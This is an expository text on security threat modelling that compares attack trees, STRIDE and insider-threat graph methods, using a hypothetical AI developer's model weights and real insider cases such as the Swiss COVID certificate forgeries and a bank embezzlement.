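In an ordinary attack tree, a defence appears only as a changed number. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues add defences as nodes, which a team can break down with AND and OR and an attacker can attack in turn. In their example of a data centre, locks protect the doors, but a burglar can force a lock or obtain a key, so the company hires a guard. The guard carries keys to every room, so the burglar can now bribe or overpower the guard or steal the keys, and the company installs cameras to prevent this. The company also requires strong passwords because attackers guess dictionary words, but employees then write them on notes or reuse them elsewhere.

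The example developer's team treats its security keys the same way, attaching them as a defence to "obtain staff credentials". The team then adds a new attack beneath them, "persuade the help desk to issue a replacement key", at a cost of 50. Reviewers can now see where the extra 50 came from and ask whether the help desk is that hard to fool.

For yes/no questions, a defended step succeeds only if the attacker can carry it out and the defence fails. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) applies this to a server that an outsider could attack over the network, a thief could carry away, or an insider could reach with a colleague's login. A properly configured firewall stops the outsider but not the thief or the insider, so an attack on the server is still possible.

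They also warn that "What does it cost?" is an incomplete question for such a tree. The team has to specify whether it means the attacker's costs or the defender's, and whether it wants the lowest, highest or average cost. Otherwise, two analysts could work correctly from the same tree and report different answers.

### How far to trust the result

The results are reliable only if the leaf values are, and those values are mostly guesses. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) notes that statistics on attackers' capabilities may be hard to obtain and that old data are of limited use in a fast-changing field. Converting verbal judgements into numbers makes calculation possible but adds no evidence. For example, *strideSEA* (2025), a method that combines STRIDE with attack trees, assigns 0.5 to a step of moderate likelihood.

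Some methods show how uncertain the result is by carrying the uncertainty in the inputs through the calculation. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* replaces each exact value with a range and grades how possible each value in that range is. *QuADTool* (2024) works with estimates and confidence intervals. Both still need someone to supply the ranges or the data behind them.

A team without such tools can at least check how wrong an estimate would have to be to change its decision. Before the developer introduces security keys, route B would become cheaper only if obtaining credentials cost more than 70, rather than the estimated 30. Afterwards the routes cost 150 and 140, so an error of just over 10 would reverse their order. The company can therefore be fairly confident that credentials were the weak point, but much less confident that the supplier is the next one.

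Attack trees also grow quickly. If an AND node has three subgoals and the attacker can achieve each in ten ways, the tree has only 30 leaves but allows 1,000 different attacks. Shostack advises fitting each tree or subtree on one page and splitting it if it doesn't fit. Splitting makes the tree easier to read, but makes steps shared between pages harder to notice.

The basic method also ignores the order of the steps, so it can miscalculate how long an attack takes. Suppose the outsider needs two weeks to find the store, three to obtain credentials and one to move the data, and can do the first two steps at the same time. The attack takes four weeks, because the data can't move until the outsider has access. Adding the times gives six weeks, which ignores the overlap between the first two steps. Taking the longest time gives three, which leaves out the week needed to move the data. Some later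 versions of attack trees add a sequential AND node, whose steps must succeed from left to right. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a method for calculating with these nodes in trees without shared steps, but leave trees with shared steps as an open problem.

A more basic problem is that nobody can prove a tree is complete. Shostack points out that a safe's designer may never think of a thief who pours liquid nitrogen on the metal and hits it with a hammer. Nothing in the tree shows that a branch is missing. A missing route can make the system look more secure than it is, because adding an alternative under an OR node can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but never raise it.

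Asking more people may uncover more attacks, but it doesn't necessarily produce a clear tree. Shostack describes a team that collected threats to American elections from published work, brainstorming and its own research. The team tried and failed to sort the threats into a tree in a group session, so individuals had to do it. He concludes that organising a tree may take one person or a very close-knit team.

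Node labels can also be a problem. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, examined a published tree for an industrial control system and found nodes called "Database" and "Incorrect estimates to customers". One is an object and the other a consequence, so neither describes an attacker's action. They argue that the method gives almost no guidance on splitting a goal into parts. They also suspect, but have not shown experimentally, that two people working separately on the same situation would draw completely different trees. That possibility is a serious concern for anyone who treats the number at the root as a measurement.

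### Starting from a goal or from the system

STRIDE starts from a diagram of the system, whereas an attack tree starts from a single goal. The example developer's 74 STRIDE questions cover altered labels and interrupted service as well as stolen weights, but they don't show which weaknesses an attacker could combine or what a combination would cost. The outsider's tree shows both, but only for stealing the weights. The company would need a separate tree for corrupting the labels, and it would have to think of that goal first.

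Shostack describes attack trees as an alternative to STRIDE but also suggests using STRIDE to check a tree for missing attacks. The check is useful here because the outsider's tree omits two threats that the developer's team found with STRIDE: someone reading the weights on their way to the inference process, and a fake server requesting them. The team should add the interception and mark it as blocked, because the company now encrypts that traffic. The team should also add the fake server and estimate its total cost. If that is less than 100, route A was not the cheapest attack.

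## What both methods miss when the attacker is an insider

In the example, the cheapest way for an outsider to copy the developer's weights cost 100. Half of that went on finding the weights and getting into an account that could read them, and the training engineer can skip both steps.

### The same tree for a training engineer

The tree keeps its shape and only the values change. The engineer knows where the weights are and has an account that opens them, so the first two steps of route A cost nothing:

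min(0 + 0 + 50, 90 + 50) = min(50, 140) = 50

Suppose the engineer also knows of a gap in the monitoring. Every night the training machines copy the latest weights to a backup company's servers. These transfers kept setting off alarms, so the security administrator exempted that destination. The engineer can open a private account with the same company and send the files there unnoticed. If this costs 5, the last step and the whole attack each cost 5.

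The table shows the cheapest attack for three people under the original defences and with each of three changes made separately. As before, the hypothetical security keys and better monitoring each add 50 to the cost of the step they protect.

| Attacker | Original defences | Security keys | Better monitoring | Exemption closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 100 | 140 | 150 | 100 |
| Training engineer | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
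| Training engineer who knows of the exemption | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

A company that looked only at the outsider would improve the monitoring. That wouldn't stop an engineer who knows of the exemption, because the monitoring would still ignore the same transfers. Security keys don't affect either engineer, since the company issues keys to both. Closing the exemption appears useless in the outsider's row, but it is the only change that affects the last row.

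Insiders also keep their knowledge after they lose access. A former training engineer with a closed account would need new credentials but would still know the rest, so the attack would cost 0 + 30 + 5 = 35. If the engineer told an outsider about the exemption, the outsider's cost would fall from 100 to 55.

These figures leave out the risk of being caught, which is greater for someone whose name is on the account. A fuller tree would include a step such as "avoid being identified from the audit log", and the difficulty of that step would depend on who can edit the log.

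Attack trees can therefore handle an insider's access and knowledge, provided someone thinks to recalculate them. Chinchani and colleagues wrote in 2005 that organisations concentrated almost exclusively on external attacks, mainly because tools for finding the weaknesses behind such attacks were readily available. They proposed a graph that records what an attacker has at each point and changes the costs accordingly.

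### Inside the boundary and within the rules

STRIDE has a similar weakness, which starts with its trust boundaries. Microsoft's three checks apply to data that cross a boundary, but five of the eleven flows in the developer's table cross none. A data engineer who changes labels works entirely inside the company's boundary. Even at a boundary, an employee passes the first two checks because they are the right person and have permission. Only the third check, whether the data are what they should be, could catch the change, but wrong labels look much like correct ones.

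The per-element table does prompt the team to ask about tampering with the labelled data. The usual answer is to restrict who can change the data, but the data engineer is one of the people who must have that access.

An insider does not need elevation of privilege either. Franqueira and van Eck, in *Defense against Insider Threat*, say that outsiders force their way in and then escalate their privileges, whereas insiders abuse access they already have. A team that looks for people gaining unauthorized privileges will miss someone who misuses privileges that came with the job.

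### Forged certificates from authorised staff

Switzerland began issuing digitally signed COVID-19 certificates on 7 June 2021. A week earlier, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had invited the public to look for flaws in the system. By late July, public and internal tests had found 136 issues and vulnerabilities, according to the NCSC (2021).

*The Danger Within* (von der Assen, Hochuli and colleagues, 2024) describes this as more than 100 vulnerabilities "discovered and mitigated". That is too generous, because a later list of the findings, the NCSC's *Swiss Covid Certificate* (2022), includes false alarms, a complaint that the app was slow to scan a code, and many problems that the government acknowledged but chose not to fix.

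The tests covered the systems that received requests from authorised issuers and signed the Covid certificates. The NCSC's *Regarding the Public Security Test (PST) of the Covid Certificate* barred public testers from tricking federal or cantonal employees and from moving from one compromised system to another. Its rules did not mention issuers who misuse their own access. Some limits were unavoidable, since a government could not reasonably invite the public to bribe its staff, but someone else then had to examine what the issuers could do.

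That December, the canton of St Gallen found about 8,000 fake vaccination certificates. Swissinfo's *Thousands of fake Covid-19 certificates uncovered in Switzerland* reported that police believed they came from people working at private test centres with access to the national system. The Swiss government had called the document "forgery-proof" in the headline of its *COVID certificate* announcement. This was true in a narrow sense, because the system would sign whatever an authorised account requested, so the forgers did not need to fake a signature.

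*Woman in Rorschach convicted of forging Covid certificates* (The Swiss Times, 2024) reports that a court convicted a test-centre worker in March 2024, though the verdict was not yet final at publication. She had let forgers use her account at seven meetings in her flat, where they issued almost 2,500 certificates. According to the indictment, she earned 24,000 francs, or about 10 francs per certificate. Buyers in the wider affair paid between 300 and 800 francs each. On an attack tree, buying a login would have been a cheaper branch than breaking the cryptography. A tip-off to the health department started the investigation.

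Another St Gallen case shows even more plainly how someone can misuse a permission without gaining a new one. Swissinfo's *Swiss doctor convicted for issuing false Covid-19 certificates* reports that a 78-year-old issued 409 recovery certificates, a type he was not authorised to issue. He said that the federal government had approved him as a "super-user", which let him issue every type, and that he hadn't known of the restriction. The court convicted him, though this verdict too was not yet final. Of the four levels that Bishop and colleagues compare, the configured system gave him the right but the ideal rule did not. The prosecutor noted that, of some 400 medical practices in the canton, only his had issued recovery certificates. Comparing issuers could have exposed him, but searching the software for a way to gain privileges would not have.

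Von der Assen and colleagues blame the test-centre forgeries on the business process, citing missing safeguards such as background checks and a two-person rule, under which a second person must approve an action. Such weaknesses easily fall outside a technical review. The NCSC list includes "ID Cards are not checked", which the NCSC ruled out of scope with the remark "Not a software bug". The entry has no further description and may concern people who check certificates at the door rather than those who issue them, but it shows how reviewers can exclude a procedural problem without disputing that it exists.

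It is harder to say how common such problems are. Franqueira and van Eck cite case studies by CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, in which more than half of the insiders exploited weaknesses in applications, processes, or procedures and policies. The figure combines software with procedure, so it can't show which matters more. However, a data flow diagram has no symbol for a procedural weakness such as a missing background check.

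### A false entry in an honest log

Administrators may also control the records meant to expose them, so the example developer keeps a copy of its audit log that the security administrator can't edit. Franqueira and van Eck likewise recommend that nobody in the organisation be able to modify audit data.

A log that nobody can alter can still contain false entries. An employee at a branch of Exchange Bank of Missouri stole $2,393,288 from customers between January 2009 and October 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri, in *Former Bank Employee Pleads Guilty to $2.4 Million Embezzlement Scheme*. She worked in IT and customer service and noticed a lack of internal controls. She first moved small sums into her own savings account, and later took money from certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term savings.

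To hide the thefts, she entered false descriptions of the transfers in the bank's computer systems, rotated the accounts she stole from, and used money from one account to repay another. She told investigators that she chose customers who knew and trusted her. An unalterable log would have preserved her false descriptions, and only someone who compared them with what the customers had asked for would have noticed that they were false.

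In *Financial insider threats*, Idensohn and Flowerday (2025) analysed the case with STRIDE, which they say is conventionally used for external threats. They also used the Fraud Triangle, a 1953 theory by the criminologist Donald Cressey that explains fraud by pressure, opportunity and a way to justify it.

The STRIDE analysis of the bank theft lists 21 threats, but only four mention the employee who committed it. One of the four is that she could have denied the transactions, although she eventually admitted them. The other 17 are general possibilities, such as an insider flooding the bank's web forms with requests. The list is useful for reviewing a bank, but its length is little indication of how well STRIDE explains this theft.

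The elevation-of-privilege entry shows how hard it is to fit an insider into the six types. Idensohn and Flowerday put the employee's use of administrative privileges there, even though they define the type as gaining *unauthorised* capabilities and describe her privileges as part of her role. The label affects the choice of defence. Their recommendations include stronger login checks and security patches, neither of which would have stopped her, because she used her own account as the software allowed. They also recommend regular reviews of administrators' rights, which could have helped by prompting a manager to ask why one person could both move money and describe the transfer.

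The Fraud Triangle adds less than it seems to. Idensohn and Flowerday acknowledge that the specific pressures on the employee are unknown and infer a financial motive from the property she bought. Her supposed justification, that wealthy customers would hardly miss the money, is also a guess. Opportunity is the best documented of the three elements, and an analysis of access would already cover it. A bank might still use the triangle as a reminder to look after staff in financial trouble, but this case can't show that doing so would have prevented the theft.

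The whole analysis also benefits from hindsight. Anyone who knows how the money was stolen can classify the theft under STRIDE, most naturally as tampering, but a team using STRIDE in 2009 might not have thought of it. Idensohn and Flowerday caution that findings from a single case may not generalise.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2026) told the employee by letter that her conviction bars her from working at an insured bank without regulators' consent. This restriction protects future employers, but the court's judgment came about 16 months after the thefts ended.

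### Who can read the threat model

When a company accepts a risk, it usually tells the people who work on the system, and some of them may be attackers. A threat model is unusually convenient for an attacker because it shows the important data stores, the routes to each, and the weaknesses the company has accepted.

At the example developer, the evaluator and the release engineer can also read the weights, so either could steal a copy at a cost of 50. If the threat model records the backup exemption as an accepted risk, that cost falls to 5 for either of them once they read the entry. The company may have accepted the exemption because an outsider would struggle to find it. It should have judged the risk by what the attack would cost an employee who had read the entry.

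The NCSC published its findings to be transparent, including problems that it left open. Two of these, "Missing audit table" and "Insufficient role based access control", sound relevant to insiders. The centre marked both "wontfix", which it explained as meaning that the system followed explicit national or European requirements and needed no change. The list gives no details of either problem, and there is no evidence that the forgers read it or needed to. The centre withheld critical vulnerabilities that it was still analysing.

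If a company keeps its whole threat model secret, its engineers can't use it to fix the problems or correct the diagram. The person who builds the model is also a risk. Chinchani and colleagues expect this work to be done by system administrators or security analysts, who often have the widest access. When evaluating security, they assume that an insider can model whatever an analyst can.

That assumption is a sensible default. Restricting the list of unfixed weaknesses to people who need it still makes sense because it keeps the evaluator from learning about the exemption by accident. But it doesn't protect against the administrator who created the exemption, or an engineer who notices that the nightly backups never set off an alarm.

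### Repeating the analysis for each role

Defenders of STRIDE and attack trees can fairly reply that neither method excludes insiders. Schneier's attack tree for a safe includes bribery, and the students in the newspaper study had to consider insiders as well as outsiders. A team can draw boundaries inside the organisation, as Idensohn and Flowerday did around the bank's main systems and its security monitoring. It can also add staff to the diagram and repeat the analysis for each role. On this view, the problem is how people use the methods.

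Adding staff to the diagram takes fairly little work. The example developer has five roles, and its access table lists eleven pairs of a role and a store that the role can use or control. If the team draws each role as an outside party and each pair as one data flow, the standard table adds 5 × 2 + 11 × 3 = 43 questions, for a total of 117.

Many of the new questions don't cover misuse by the insider, though. For the flow from the weights to the training engineer, the table's questions cover whether someone else could read or alter the files on the way, or stop them from arriving, but not what the engineer might do with the files afterwards. Shostack noticed this gap in the table, and the team would have to fill it with questions of its own.

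Repeating the original analysis for each role is more thorough. The team asks each of the 74 questions about the data engineer, then the training engineer, and so on through all five roles, for a total of 370 questions. Many answers will be quick or the same for several roles, so the work needn't take five times as long. But teams already lose interest in long sessions, and a single pass through a diagram of this size can take an analyst weeks.

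The team could save time by asking only about the parts of the system that each role can use. That would cover people who stay within their permissions but miss those who go beyond them, for example by borrowing a colleague's login. It would also miss two people working together, which Idensohn and Flowerday list among the risks that remain after their own analysis. Five roles make ten pairs, and asking all 74 questions about each pair would add 740 more.

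Attack trees take much less work to repeat. The tree for stealing the weights has only four different steps, so the team needs four values for each role, or 20 in all. The tree may also need new branches, because the outsider's version has no place for an administrator who grants access and then edits the log. The number of trees adds more work. Insiders may want money, revenge or an advantage in their next job, and Franqueira and van Eck warn that this range of goals can create so many possibilities that attack trees become unusable.

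Asking more questions won't reveal a flaw that only the insider knows. If the security administrator never recorded the backup exemption, an honest and careful team would put the training engineer's cost at 50 when it was 5. The assumption that an insider can model whatever an analyst can doesn't hold in reverse. Chinchani and colleagues noted that no tools existed to scan for insider weaknesses, so much of the work fell to the analyst. Interviewing staff will uncover some of these flaws, but a person who plans to exploit one has a strong reason not to mention it.

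The team can still test how much depends on each defence by assuming that an unknown flaw reduces the cost of defeating it to 5. For the outsider, such a flaw in the login system would lower the cost of the cheapest attack from 100 to 75, and one in the monitoring or in the supplier's defences would lower it to 55. For the training engineer, a flaw in the monitoring would lower it to 5, because the monitoring is the only defence in the way. The team can discover this without knowing about the exemption, and it is a good reason to add a second defence that the engineer does not control.

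## Attack trees and graphs built around what an insider can reach and knows

In an ordinary attack tree, the training engineer's knowledge of the backup exemption appears only as a lower number, 5 instead of 50, which the team has to work out for itself. Two approaches published in 2005 model the insider directly. One cuts the tree down to the attacks that a person's job makes possible. The other maps where useful knowledge is, who can get it and how much easier it makes an attack.

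### A tree for one person's declared work

*Using Attack Trees to Identify Malicious Attacks from Authorized Insiders* (Ray and Poolsapassit, 2005) builds on an earlier monitoring scheme in which users declare, before logging in, what they intend to do. A program turns the declaration into a list of entries, each giving a person, an action, an object and a time period, such as (training engineer, copy, weights, 1 to 3 a.m.). While the user works, a monitor compares each command with the list and raises an alert if the user strays too far from it.

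That scheme can catch people who depart from their plans, but not those who attack while keeping to them. To find such attacks, Ray and Poolsapassit compare the user's plan with an attack tree. Each node in their tree is a state the attacker has reached, and each line between nodes stands for the actions that lead from one state to the next. They delete every line that needs an action missing from the plan, and then every goal that no remaining line leads to. The tree that remains shows the attacks this user could carry out while doing only declared work. If nothing remains, the user's job poses no threat, at least from the attacks in the original tree.

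Suppose the example developer's training engineer also looks after the nightly backup. The engineer's plan includes copying the weights to a working folder, packing them into an archive, logging in to the backup company and sending the archive there. It doesn't specify which of the backup company's accounts should receive it. The tree for stealing the weights through the exemption might look like this:

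- **Weights in a private account at the backup company (AND)**
  - **A working copy of the weights (OR)**
    - The user's account can open the weights store
    - The user's account can grant access to the store
  - **A connection that the monitoring ignores (OR)**
    - The monitoring exempts the backup company
    - The user's account can change the monitoring rules

The engineer's plan doesn't include granting access or changing the rules, so the second option in each pair disappears. The rest of the tree stays, because the plan covers every step.

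Each node carries a label (n, m), where m is the least effort needed to reach that state and n counts the steps the user has already completed. Every line in the tree costs one unit of effort, so:

- For a leaf, m = 0.
- For an AND node, m is the sum of the children's m plus the number of children.
- For an OR node, m is the smallest child's m plus 1.

Each OR node in the engineer's tree has m = 0 + 1 = 1, and the root has m = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The four units are the four actions in the plan. The labels then change as the engineer works:

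| Latest action | Working copy | Connection | Root | n/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Copies the weights to a working folder | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 4) | 1/4 |
| Logs in to the backup company | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | 1/2 |
| Packs the archive | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | 1/2 |
| Sends it to a private account | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 1 |

Packing the archive makes no difference because an AND node adds its own steps to n only once the attacker has reached it.

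The method has two minor flaws. At an OR node, the running calculation follows the branch on which the attacker has got furthest, even if another branch is shorter. In Ray and Poolsapassit's worked example, the attacker's progress is 3/10, although the rules above give the root an m of 8. The trimming procedure also keeps an AND goal even if only one of its branches survives. Suppose the data engineer sends backups of the labelled data to the same company. The data engineer can't copy the weights, so no attack should remain, but the procedure as published would leave a two-step tree and could raise an alarm about an attack this person can't complete.

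### Progress or probability

The ratio n/m is better read as progress through the attack than as the probability that the attack succeeds, which is what Ray and Poolsapassit call it. An honest engineer who runs the nightly backup copies the weights and logs in to the backup company, so the ratio reaches 1/2 every night. If that were a probability, about half of those nights would end in theft. The calculation also counts every step equally, although logging in to the backup company is routine and sending the weights to a private account is a crime. To estimate a probability, the developer would need to know how often people who had got this far went on to steal something.

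A measure of progress can still serve as an early warning. When the ratio reaches a threshold, the system could record more activity, save its state more often and move essential services to a safer part of the network. Once a company sets a threshold, it can count how many alerts came from honest work, although Ray and Poolsapassit argue that nobody can assign a false-alarm rate to their method because it gives a continuous estimate. A threshold of 1/2 would put the example developer on alert every night, while any higher threshold would trigger an alert only after the weights had gone.

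Another problem is that the ratio never falls. If the developer closed the exemption while the engineer was halfway through, the ratio would stay at 1/2. Ray and Poolsapassit acknowledged this and planned to fix it before building a prototype and running simulations.

In a shared tree, one person's working copy and another's connection to the backup company would look like a single attack, even if the two had never met. Separate trees prevent this mistake, and the company can keep the shared tree as well if it suspects collusion.

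The method's biggest limitation is its scope. It assumes that the team can list the possible attacks in advance, which Ray and Poolsapassit consider reasonable for known attacks. They also exclude attacks that use information or resources outside the computer system, because these are much harder to prevent or detect. The tree therefore wouldn't change if the security administrator told a colleague about the exemption in person.

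### A graph that includes knowledge

The second approach, the key challenge graph of Chinchani and colleagues, explicitly represents knowledge. A "key" is any information or capability that helps an attacker, such as a password, a customer's date of birth or the use of a computer.

| Part of the graph | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Vertex | A computer or person from which an attacker can gain something |
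| Key | The information or capability gained there |
| Edge | A channel from one vertex to another, such as a network connection or a telephone line |
| Key challenge (k, c1, c2) | The cost of using an edge: c1 without key k, c2 with it |

The attacker starts with control of one or more vertices, V0, and wants to reach one or more targets. The attacker keeps control of every vertex reached, along with its key. Normally c1 is much larger than c2, because breaking through a password check is harder than typing the password.

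If V* is the set of vertices the attacker already controls, the cost of adding a new vertex v is that of the cheapest edge into it:

c(v, V*) = the lowest cost of any edge from a vertex in V* to v

The cost of a whole attack, which visits v1, v2 and so on up to vm, is the sum of these costs:

cost = c(v1, V0) + c(v2, V0 ∪ {v1}) + … + c(vm, V0 ∪ {v1, …, vm−1})

The symbol ∪ adds the vertices in the braces to the attacker's set. The formula recalculates the cost at each step because a key picked up earlier can lower the cost of a later edge.

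Chinchani and colleagues illustrate this with a bank. A teller may handle transactions of up to $5,000 on personal accounts, but only a manager may handle business accounts. The manager does this by presenting credentials to a server, which issues a temporary session key for the business database. The teller knows that the manager rarely installs security updates.

In the teller's most likely attack, the teller breaks into the manager's computer through a flaw that an update would have fixed, uses the manager's credentials to get a session key, and then uses that key to enter the business database. Only the first step exploits a flaw. In the other two, the bank's systems work as designed for anyone who has the right key. A firewall protects the database from outsiders but does not stop this attack. The cheapest remedy is to update the manager's computer.

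### The exemption as a key

The example developer's team can draw the exemption in the same way. The edge from the training engineer's workstation to the weights store has a cost of 50, the figure used earlier for moving a copy past the monitoring. The cost falls to 5 for someone who holds the key "knows of the exemption".

The team places this key on the company's internal wiki because a page there describes the exemption. The edge from the workstation to the wiki has a weight of 0 for staff, who have a login, and 30 for anyone else. The team then compares a training engineer who hasn't yet read the page with an intruder who has taken over the engineer's workstation but has no wiki login.

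| Attack | Training engineer | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Weights store directly | 50 | 50 |
| Wiki, then weights store | 0 + 5 = 5 | 30 + 5 = 35 |

The lowest attack costs are therefore 5 and 35, and both attacks begin at the wiki. No edge leads from the wiki to the weights store, so the attacker reads the page, returns to the workstation and uses the edge that was there from the start. The attack is a sequence of places visited rather than a path through the graph. An ordinary route-finding program with fixed costs would give 50 for both attackers, because it would treat the wiki as a dead end.

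A team can show the same choice in an attack tree by drawing two routes, one with the knowledge and one without. But it would have to do this for every fact that changes how hard a step is, and every combination of such facts. In the graph, each fact appears once, at the place where someone can learn it.

The graph also shows what the team could change besides the monitoring. Removing the page would raise both costs to 50, provided that the attacker hadn't read it and couldn't learn the same thing elsewhere. Requiring a stronger wiki login that costs an intruder 60 to get past would leave the engineer's cost unchanged but raise the intruder's from 35 to 50, since the direct route would then be cheaper.

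An analyst builds a graph by working backwards from each target, finding the computers and people with access to it, the key each connection requires, and the places where someone could get that key. Those places become new targets, and the analyst repeats the process until no new ones turn up. At the example developer, this would prompt the analyst to ask where the company has written down its exemptions, which neither STRIDE nor the outsider's attack tree would do. The analyst still has to know that the exemption exists.

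The same rules cover collusion. If the data engineer and the security administrator work together, the team puts both in V0 and calculates the cost as if one person held all their keys. Checking all ten pairs of roles takes ten more calculations on the same graph. Each result is a lower limit on the cost of collusion, because the formula leaves out the difficulty of finding a willing partner and the risk that the partner will report the plan.

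The costs are as uncertain as those in an attack tree. Chinchani and colleagues treat them as relative measures of how well a defence resists attack, and accept that two analysts may assign different values. An analyst can use published standards for encryption, but there is no such standard for the chance that a colleague will answer a question over the telephone.

### Why the cheapest attack is hard to find

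With one wiki page, the team can compare the two attacks by hand. In a large graph, an attacker might visit dozens of places to collect keys, and the order matters. Chinchani and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest attack is NP-hard, as it is in attack trees with shared steps.

Their proof turns a well-known logic problem into a graph. The problem is to find yes/no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. In the graph, the attacker passes one junction for each choice and picks up either a "yes" key or a "no" key, at a cost of 2. The attacker then reaches a row of gates, one for each condition, and can pass each gate free with any one of three keys. With n choices, an attack costing 2n exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution. A fast method for finding the cheapest attack would therefore solve the logic problem quickly, and nobody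 knows a fast way to solve it.

Chinchani and colleagues show that even approximating the cost of the cheapest attack is hard if the answer must be guaranteed to fall within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−δ)) of the true cost. Here n measures the size of the problem, and δ shrinks slowly as n grows. The factor eventually exceeds any fixed number, so an analyst can't count on a fast method whose answer is never more than, say, ten times too high. This result concerns the worst case, and a real company's graph may be much easier to analyse.

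Chinchani and colleagues tested two programs. The first tries every possible sequence, which guarantees the right answer but soon becomes impractical. The second is greedy, meaning it always takes the step that looks best at the moment. For each place the attacker could visit next, it checks whether the key there would reduce the effort of the rest of the route by more than the visit adds. It takes the best such key and repeats the process until no single visit lowers the total effort.

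They compared the two programs' answers on 1,000 random graphs of 15 vertices each. The greedy program did very well when the attack visited only three or four vertices, but its costs were further above the true minimum when the attack visited 10 to 15. They suggest that a longer attack gives the program more chances to make mistakes, which build up. In separate speed tests on graphs of 3 to 20 vertices, the exhaustive program was already very slow at 13 to 15. The greedy program handled graphs of 200 to 300 vertices in 15 to 20 minutes.

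A small change to the example developer shows how the greedy program can miss the lowest-cost attack. Suppose the wiki page has its own password, which someone has pinned to a noticeboard. Reading the noticeboard costs nothing, but opening the page without the password costs 60. The engineer's lowest-cost attack is to read the noticeboard, open the page and copy the weights, for a total of 5. The greedy program checks the noticeboard first, but the password alone doesn't lower the cost of copying the weights. It then checks the page, but 60 + 5 is more than 50. Neither visit lowers the cost on its own, so the program stops at 50.

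An error in this direction is dangerous because it makes the company look better protected than it is. The test is also limited because real networks aren't random, and the researchers could check the greedy program's answers only on graphs small enough for the exhaustive program to solve. A graph of the example developer's five staff, their five workstations, the four processes, the four stores and the wiki would already have 19 vertices.

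### From the graph to a working tool

The same research group later renamed its graphs capability acquisition graphs and built a tool for them. *Insider Threat Analysis Using Information-Centric Modeling* (Ha, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2007) describes the tool. The analyst draws the network, and the tool converts the drawing into a graph and lists several of the easiest attacks, because an attacker who expects monitoring on the easiest route might choose another. Ha and colleagues found the exhaustive method impractical for graphs with more than 20 vertices, so the tool also offers faster methods that may miss the easiest attack.

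The tool calculates the cost of an edge from scores for such things as the type of login and how quickly the company installs updates. It takes the average of the scores and raises 2 to that power:

cost = 2^((s1 + s2 + … + sk)/k)

Here, s1 to sk are the k scores. Suppose a service scores 5 for its login and 1 for its unencrypted traffic. The average is 3, so the cost is 2³ = 8. An attacker who can read the traffic may need to overcome only the weaker defence, which has a cost of 2¹ = 2 on its own. Averaging can therefore overstate the cost of an attack, although analysts can change the costs by hand.

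Ha and colleagues tried the tool on a network of 22 machines in four departments. It found that someone with an ordinary account on one machine could log in to another, exploit a flaw in its login service to gain full control, and open a protected file. Every service in this network had at least one flaw that gave full control, so the tool could be expected to find a route. The tool also recommended placing sensors at the attacker's starting point, the target and the network equipment between them, which Ha and colleagues say was to be expected.

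The automatic conversion covers machines, accounts and known software flaws. The analyst still has to add most of the links between people, such as who might give away a password over the telephone. These links are often the most important ones for insider risk.

A graph also goes out of date as information moves. *Insider Abuse Comprehension through Capability Acquisition Graphs* (Mathew, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2008) describes an administrator who copies part of a top-secret document into a less secret one. Weeks or even years later, a programmer who needs the second document for a project copies the passage into a public file, perhaps one with his own payroll details. A secretary then sends that file to someone outside the organisation. Each action looks like normal work, but together they leak top-secret information.

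Mathew and colleagues suggest rebuilding the graph at regular intervals from records of who opened, copied or moved what. If the cost of reaching an important document has fallen below a chosen limit, an analyst looks at what changed. They prefer intervals to continuous updates because the calculation is slow. At the example developer, such a check could show that the engineer's cost had dropped from 50 to 5 on the day someone published the wiki page. It would work only if a person or program recognised what the page revealed. In Mathew and colleagues' illustrative story, the administrator could copy just a summary, which a record of file movements might miss. The story doesn't show how often the method would catch a real leak.

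### Listing methods instead of goals

Franqueira and van Eck are more interested in how many kinds of attack a team thinks of than in what one attack costs. Because insiders have many possible goals, Franqueira and van Eck build their trees around the means that different goals have in common. They call these decomposition trees and contrast them with attack trees, which follow one goal in depth.

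There are four trees. "Pre-attack" covers preparation, such as guessing a password or persuading a colleague to share theirs. "Gain access" includes using the insider's own account, a colleague's unlocked computer or an account that should have been closed. "Abuse access" includes altering data, copying files to a portable device and planting malicious code. "Abuse permission" covers weaknesses in how an organisation assigns authority, such as letting people keep their old permissions after they change jobs.

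Every step of an attack uses the second tree, since even the most trusted employee needs access. Each step may or may not include preparation, and it then abuses access, permission or both, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 combinations. In one of Franqueira and van Eck's examples, one insider wants to delete the organisation's files and another wants to disrupt its network so that the share price falls. Both could plant a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does damage when some condition is met, through a secret account created for the purpose or an old account that nobody had closed. A defence against these methods works whatever the insider's motive.

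The example developer's team could check which branches of the four trees apply to the weights. It might discover, when checking the fourth tree's "Accumulate privileges" branch, that the evaluator used to be a training engineer and can still change the weights they now test. The access table wouldn't show this, because it lists the access each role should have.

Franqueira and van Eck rank threats only by the strength of the existing defence, rating the risk as low where the defence is strong and high where it is weak. They don't use probabilities because they doubt that anyone can give a meaningful one for an insider attack. They admit that the rating is subjective, and it also leaves out how much harm an attack would do.

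Franqueira and van Eck try the method on Chinchani and colleagues' bank and find nine risks, five of them high, including the teller's attack through the manager's computer. They rate the risk of a manager using fraudulent transactions to pay a spouse or partner as low because they say the defence is strong, but they don't say what it is. Since the manager has the authority to make these payments, this low rating needs more support than any other on the list. The bank is fictional, and they had not yet run the trial they planned at a large Dutch organisation.

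### Finding who did it

Attack trees can also help a company work out who was responsible for an attack. Ordinary trees describe what happened but not who did it, so Ibrahim, Rehwald and colleagues add suspects to the tree in *Causal Model Extraction from Attack Trees to Attribute Malicious Insiders Attacks* (2020). This is possible with insiders because the company already knows who had access.

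In their main example, someone has stolen an encryption key. To do so, the thief had to read both the encrypted key and the pass-phrase that unlocks it, and two administrators, Suzy and Billy, had access to both. Ibrahim and colleagues can copy the tree for each suspect above or below the AND node. If they do it above, the possible explanations are:

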